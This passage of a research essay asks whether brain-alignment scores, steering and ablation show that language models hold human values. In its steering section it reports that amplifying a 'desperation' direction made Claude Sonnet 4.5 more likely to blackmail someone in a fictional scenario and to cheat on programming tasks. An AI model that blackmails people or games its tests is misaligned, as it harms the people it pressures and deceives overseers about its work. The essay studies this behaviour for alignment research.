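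People also consider feelings when they judge whether someone holds a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that Jesse Prinz uses to argue for internalism. Participants read about two marijuana smokers. One says that smoking it is wrong but feels no guilt and doesn't mind when others do it. The other says that it isn't wrong but feels guilty and thinks badly of others who smoke. Most participants decided that the second smoker was the one who really thought it wrong. They discounted what the smokers said, which is a reason to be careful with a model's own statements about its values. They also relied on guilt, and nobody knows how to establish whether a language model has anything like it. On Schwitzgebel's view, a model with the right behavior and no feelings would only partly fit the pattern, and whether it holds the value may not have a yes-or-no answer.

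### Shared representations as a starting point

A more modest view is that shared representations make shared values easier to instill, though they don't amount to them. Karpov and colleagues may have had this in mind when they hoped that greater similarity to the brain would help with alignment. The two versions of the peanut story show why the idea makes sense. Suppose developers want a model to treat deliberate poisoning as worse than an accident. If the model's features record only that the cousin ended up in the hospital, they don't distinguish the two cases, and no amount of reward and penalty based on those features will teach the model to treat them differently. If it already represents who knew what, a few examples might be enough.

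How a model represents acts also affects how it generalizes from training. Suppose developers penalize a model for approving of ten violent assaults. If it groups acts as people do, it might learn to disapprove of cruelty. If it groups them mainly by whether there is blood, it might learn to disapprove of surgery but not of a campaign of abusive anonymous letters. In this sense, a model needs suitable representations before it can hold human values, although it could acquire those representations during training.

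But the same representations make the opposite values just as easy to instill. In the equation for the two readers, changing the sign of one weight turned disapproval into enjoyment, and a developer could do something similar by rewarding the model for cruelty. Torturers and con artists rely on a good understanding of what hurts people. So the view supports only the claim that a model with human-like representations would learn human values more easily if someone trained it to. Developers would still have to do that training and then check the model's conduct.

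It also needs evidence that the brain score measures the relevant kind of similarity. Researchers could compare language models whose features differ in how well they predict brain responses to moral content, after controlling for text length and general word meaning. They would give each model the same few examples of a value and test it on cases with different settings and vocabulary. If the models with better brain scores generalized better than others of the same size and ability, the scores would be useful for alignment. Otherwise, it would be easier to ask the models directly which acts are alike. Karpov and colleagues came closest to such a test, but their null result is only weak evidence against the idea.

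## Testing what a representation does inside the model

A good brain score doesn't establish whether the model uses the information that predicts brain activity, as the sentence lengths in untrained GPT2-XL showed. To find out, researchers have to change one representation, leave the rest of the model alone, and see whether the output changes. In *steering*, they shift the activations in a chosen direction while the model generates text. In *ablation*, they set chosen units (individual numbers in a layer's output) to zero.

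Researchers can erase a model's representation of other people's distress and see whether its replies change. If they stay the same, the representation probably doesn't control the model's behavior, even if it predicts amygdala activity well. If the replies become callous, the model's choices depend on the representation, which is one condition for holding a value. This dependence isn't sufficient, because a con artist's choices also depend on what he knows about his victims' feelings. Researchers also need to know whether the representation leads the model to help people or exploit them.

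### Steering with emotion directions

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), whose method Ma and Li adapted for their MEG study, looked for such effects in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As in that study, the model wrote stories on 100 topics for each emotion *e*. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged its activations *h* over these stories and subtracted the average over all emotions:

$$v_e=\bar h_e-\bar h$$

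Every emotion has the same topics, so a setting that occurs in the stories about fear also occurs in the stories about pride and mostly cancels out. The remaining direction, *v*, represents the emotion. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this direction to its activations as it writes:

$$h'=h+\alpha v_e$$

A positive α strengthens the emotion's representation and a negative α weakens it.

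Steering changed which activities the model preferred and how often it misbehaved in tests. Strengthening its representation of desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario and to cheat on programming tasks, while strengthening its representation of calm made both less likely. Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects *functional emotions*, meaning patterns of behavior that resemble those of a person feeling an emotion and that depend on the model's representation of that emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they think its functional emotions may work quite differently from human ones.

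A brain score could not have shown this effect on behavior. Ma and Li found that directions of this kind in Qwen3-8B predict listeners' brain responses, but they don't report steering that model, so the steering and brain results come from different models. Doing both in one model would test whether the directions that best predict brain responses also affect behavior most, which isn't guaranteed.

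The result can also be explained without assuming that the model feels desperate. Desperate characters in stories often break rules, so the direction for desperation may represent what usually happens in such stories as well as the feeling. Steering would then make the model continue the text as a desperate character would. This makes little difference for predicting the model's behavior, because a model that blackmails someone in character has still written the threat, but it matters a great deal for whether the model has feelings.

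Steering shows only what a representation can do when researchers amplify it, possibly far beyond its normal range. Comparing the results with those from steering with random directions of the same length helps rule out general damage to the model as the cause. Weakening the representation during ordinary use is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it.

Steering a model's representations of emotion could help measure how firmly it holds a value such as honesty. An honest person may lie when desperate enough, and some people have to be more desperate than others. Researchers could similarly measure how far they have to steer a model toward desperation before it deceives a user. Two models that are equally honest in ordinary tests might need very different amounts of steering.

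### Ablating theory-of-mind units

Researchers use belief and photograph stories to find the voxels of a person's theory-of-mind network, and they can use the same stories to look for theory-of-mind units in a language model. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlKhamissi and colleagues developed this approach in 2025 and found no strong evidence of such units, but used a very small set of stories.

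Tsvilodub and colleagues used a much larger set of 1,400 new items, which GPT-5 wrote based on material from earlier brain studies. The items cover the classic belief stories, irony and deceit, economic games, and responsibility for harmful decisions. For each set, the researchers selected the units whose activations differed most between stories that require reasoning about minds and control stories, up to 1 percent of all units. They set these units to zero in 20 models and retested the models on questions about mental states and on *pragmatic reasoning*, working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units that hardly distinguished the two kinds of story.

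Ablating the theory-of-mind units lowered accuracy on both mental-state and pragmatics questions, by an estimated 0.25 and 0.30. The models use these units for more than one task, which supports the researchers' hypothesis that understanding mental states and understanding what speakers mean depend on shared mechanisms. But these estimated drops were only 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from the control ablation. If the estimates are log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, a model that had answered 65 percent of the mental-state questions correctly would fall to about 59 percent after the theory-of-mind ablation and 61 percent after the control, so most of the loss would come from zeroing any units at all.

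It is also unclear whether the units are specific to reasoning about minds. Ablating them did not credibly reduce accuracy on two tests of general language ability, but the researchers couldn't show that the drop was smaller than on the pragmatic questions. The ablation did similar damage to entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where as a text describes changes. This makes sense, because a reader has to know where the keys are to see that Tom is wrong about them.

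The results for moral material are weaker still. Disabling the units that Tsvilodub and colleagues located with the stories about responsibility did no more damage than disabling control units. But the model was then tested on questions about mental states and pragmatics, so the experiment doesn't show whether these units affect moral judgments. The experiment also included no brain recordings, and nobody has checked in a scanner that the new stories activate the human network. Even a clean result would show only that the units help a model answer questions about what people think, an ability that both the nurse and the mugger need.

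### Training a model to lose its fit to the brain

Researchers can also intervene on the brain score itself. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (March 2026), Merlin and Toneva trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model to become bad at predicting brain activity. They attached a linear formula that predicts fMRI responses from the model's activations. During training, the formula learns to predict the responses as well as it can, while the model learns to make its predictions fail. At the same time, the model continues to practice predicting text, with the loss

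$$\mathcal{L}=0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}$$

The recordings came from eight people reading the *Harry Potter* chapter and six people reading Moth stories. As a control, Merlin and Toneva trained other copies in the same way but shuffled the order of the brain images so that they no longer matched the text. They compared two copies only if the one trained on unshuffled images had lost its fit to the brain and both predicted text about equally well.

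On more than 200 data sets, the models that had lost their fit to brain activity did worse overall than the controls, most clearly on tasks about meaning and sentence structure. The overall difference was significant for BERT and Llama, borderline for GPT-2 trained on the *Harry Potter* recordings (*p* = 0.055), and inconsistent for GPT-2 trained on the Moth recordings, where the training had not removed much of the fit. Merlin and Toneva also trained copies to predict brain activity better. These beat the controls in every setting, but the original models still did better in some.

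Merlin and Toneva's experiment shows that the information that predicts brain activity overlaps with the information these language tasks require. It is less clear that fit to the brain is itself necessary for good language ability, as they conclude. The training targeted voxels in language regions, which respond to word meaning and sentence structure, so a model that no longer predicts them has probably lost some of its information about both. The shuffled images gave the control copies little to unlearn. A stricter control would remove a similar amount of linguistic information chosen without brain data, for example whatever predicts static word embeddings.

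The 200 tasks also measure what a classifier can read out of the model's activations, such as whether a sentence contains a negation. Merlin and Toneva changed the representations, but the only behavior they tested afterward was the model's ability to predict text. They mention the hope that models closer to the brain will be safer and more trustworthy, but their tasks don't test this. Researchers could test it with the same method by training a model to lose its fit to activity in the theory-of-mind network and then looking at how it treats people.

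### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers routinely change a model's behavior when they turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. *Instruction tuning* trains the model further on requests paired with good answers. If a user asks how to apologize to a sister, a base model might add three more questions, as if it were completing a list from an advice forum, while the tuned version gives advice. The two models behave very differently but share an architecture and most of their training, so comparing their brain scores is an easy way to test whether the score is sensitive to behavior.

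In the first large comparison, *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) tested eight base models and 17 instruction-tuned ones on three sets of brain recordings. Tuning raised the score by a relative 6.2 percent on average, which would take a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.32. Some of the larger models gained little or nothing. The researchers also tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model twice on the same data, once with the instructions and once without them. Both versions improved, so part of the gain comes from additional text, but the version tuned with instructions improved more.

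Across the models, the brain score correlated at 0.81 with a test of knowledge in 57 subject areas and at 0.95 with the logarithm of model size. Its correlations with algorithmic reasoning (0.19) and language understanding (0.16) were not significant, though the models were so poor at some of these tasks that a link would have been hard to detect. Aw and colleagues conclude that world knowledge is a key factor, but model size could explain much of the correlation with knowledge, because larger models usually know more. If knowledge correlated with size at 0.85, that alone would produce a correlation of about 0.81 between knowledge and the brain score (0.95 × 0.85).

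Tuning did not bring the models closer to human reading times for each word, the only behavioral measure in the study. The brain result needs retesting because Hadidi and colleagues list it among the findings that may depend on shuffled data splits.

Later studies disagree. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) reports that models with alignment training, which aims to make them follow human values, were more similar to brain signals than their base versions, and that this training had a larger effect than model size. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) gave a video-processing model the instruction "Describe the video" before and after instruction tuning, and also found an improvement.

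Lei, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?*, compared five base models with their tuned versions, using brain recordings of Mandarin speakers listening to *The Little Prince*. The tuned versions were better at matching Chinese sentences with their English translations, but their gain in brain score was only marginally significant. The paper describes this gain more confidently in its conclusion than in its results. With five pairs, a one-sided permutation test can't produce a *p*-value below 1 in 32 (about 0.031), so the gain could be significant only if brain scores rose in all five pairs.

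Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing in the human brain*, tested whether tuning improves a model's fit beyond what size achieves. According to Nastase's (2025) commentary on the work, *Larger language models better align with the reading brain*, larger models fit people's reading behavior and brain activity better, but tuning brought no similar benefit.

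Tuning sometimes raises a model's brain score slightly and sometimes doesn't. Its effect on behavior is large and obvious to anyone who uses the tuned and untuned versions, so the score is at best a very weak measure of that change.

### Why the score may miss conduct

Researchers usually run a story through the base model and the tuned model and record the activations. Neither model has to answer anyone, so the procedure shows little about how each would act. Much of the difference between them may appear only when the text contains a request, just as a doctor and a con artist may follow Hixson's story in the same way but respond differently when asked for something.

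The choice of brain region also matters. Many of these studies score models on the language network. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) concludes that this network is best modeled by formal aspects of language, such as grammar, rather than functional ones, such as using language to reason or deal with people. If so, a score from the language network would miss much of the effect of tuning, which mainly changes how a model uses language. The paper's conclusion fits poorly with the link to world knowledge that Aw and colleagues found, unless model size explains that link.

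Sourati and colleagues built six experts from each language model and checked the experts' behavior before comparing their fit to brain activity. A separate model, which was not shown the instructions, rated the stories written by the prompted experts, and the experts did write more about their own domains. Yet on recordings of 49 people, prompting LLaMA to act as an expert changed the whole-brain score by only 0.1 percent, and giving it further training instead changed the score by 1.0 percent. Neither change was significant. A change in behavior can therefore leave the overall score almost unchanged while the fit shifts between regions. Sourati and colleagues suggest that this may explain the null result of Gao and colleagues.

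The regional shifts followed behavior to some extent. Under prompting, LLaMA's experts differed most in what they wrote, followed by Phi-4's and Qwen's, and the three models ranked in the same order on how well their experts fit the matching brain regions. But this compares only three base models, and within one model's set of experts, the more specialized ones did not match their regions better. Further training made the spatial expert one of the more specialized by the behavioral measure, but its fit to the spatial regions stayed at chance.

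Changes unrelated to a domain can also alter the predictions a lot. Sourati and colleagues trained control models on text in altered styles, including pirate English. The controls differed from one another nearly four times as much as the experts did, although not in the regions that the domains predict. A study of values would need to separate changes in a model's values from changes in its writing style.

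### Training copies toward opposite values

The most direct test would be to train two copies of one model toward opposite values and compare their brain scores. Both copies' training examples should contain the same situations and, as far as possible, the same words. For example, when a user asks for a message that will humiliate his sister, one copy learns to refuse and suggest that he talk to her, while the other learns to write the message and make it hurt more. Researchers would also need copies trained on unrelated material, and several pairs trained from different random starting points to see how much the score varies by chance.

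Researchers would then have to confirm that the two copies of the model behave differently even when nobody seems to be checking. Otherwise, the copies might differ only in whether they refuse certain phrases.

The brain data should come from people who read social and moral stories, such as the crossed stories about peanuts and bicycles, and who also do a task that locates each reader's theory-of-mind network. Researchers would fit a separate encoding model to each copy of the language model, control for text length and general word meaning, and compare how well the encoding models predict brain activity for new stories.

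The opposite values may well leave the score unchanged, because the regression can absorb a difference between two models as it did the difference between the two readers of Draco's trick. Let *h* be the kind copy's activations for a passage, and suppose that training has given the cruel copy the activations *Mh*, where *M* is a matrix that can be inverted. Any prediction from the kind copy is then also available from the cruel one:

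$$\beta^\top h=\left((M^{-1})^\top\beta\right)^\top(Mh)$$

If *M* only reverses the sign of a feature that encodes whether someone gets hurt, the regression reverses the sign of that feature's weight, and even the ridge penalty stays the same because it depends only on the size of the weights. The copies could also have identical activations in the layer that researchers use and differ only in later layers, where the model turns its information into a reply.

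A real difference in training would change the activations in less tidy ways, so the experiment is still worth doing. Its possible results would mean different things:

- **The scores are equal.** The brain score doesn't register which value the model holds, so a high score is no evidence of good values. This conclusion requires enough data to detect a small difference. The advantages that Sourati and colleagues found were around 0.001 in correlation, so a study with a handful of readers could easily miss one.
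- **The kind copy scores higher.** The score may register the value, or the training in cruelty may have damaged the model's information about people. Researchers could check whether the cruel copy still predicts text equally well and can still say which acts people condemn. If it can, they could test readers who enjoy the cruelty in a story. A score that registers values should favor the cruel copy for those readers.
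- **The cruel copy scores higher.** This would be awkward for anyone who uses the score as a sign of good values. It is possible, because a model that learns to hurt people may need more detailed information about what hurts them.
- **Both copies change equally compared with the original.** The score then registers practice with moral material, whichever lesson the model draws from it.

Researchers could add a test that is sensitive to direction by fitting the regression to the kind copy and applying the same weights, without refitting, to the cruel copy's activations. If a feature has changed sign, the predictions for voxels that depend on it will be wrong. Wrong predictions would show that the copies represent something differently, but the difference could be one of style, so researchers would also need to test the copies trained on unrelated material.

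Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Sourati and colleagues come closest, but their experts differ in subject matter, not values. Karpov and colleagues trained models on answers to moral questions but did not train a version on the opposite answers. Existing methods would suffice, because developers routinely train copies of a model on different examples. But in the public recordings that Karpov and colleagues used, each person read each scenario only once, so researchers would probably need new scans with repeated readings to detect such small differences.
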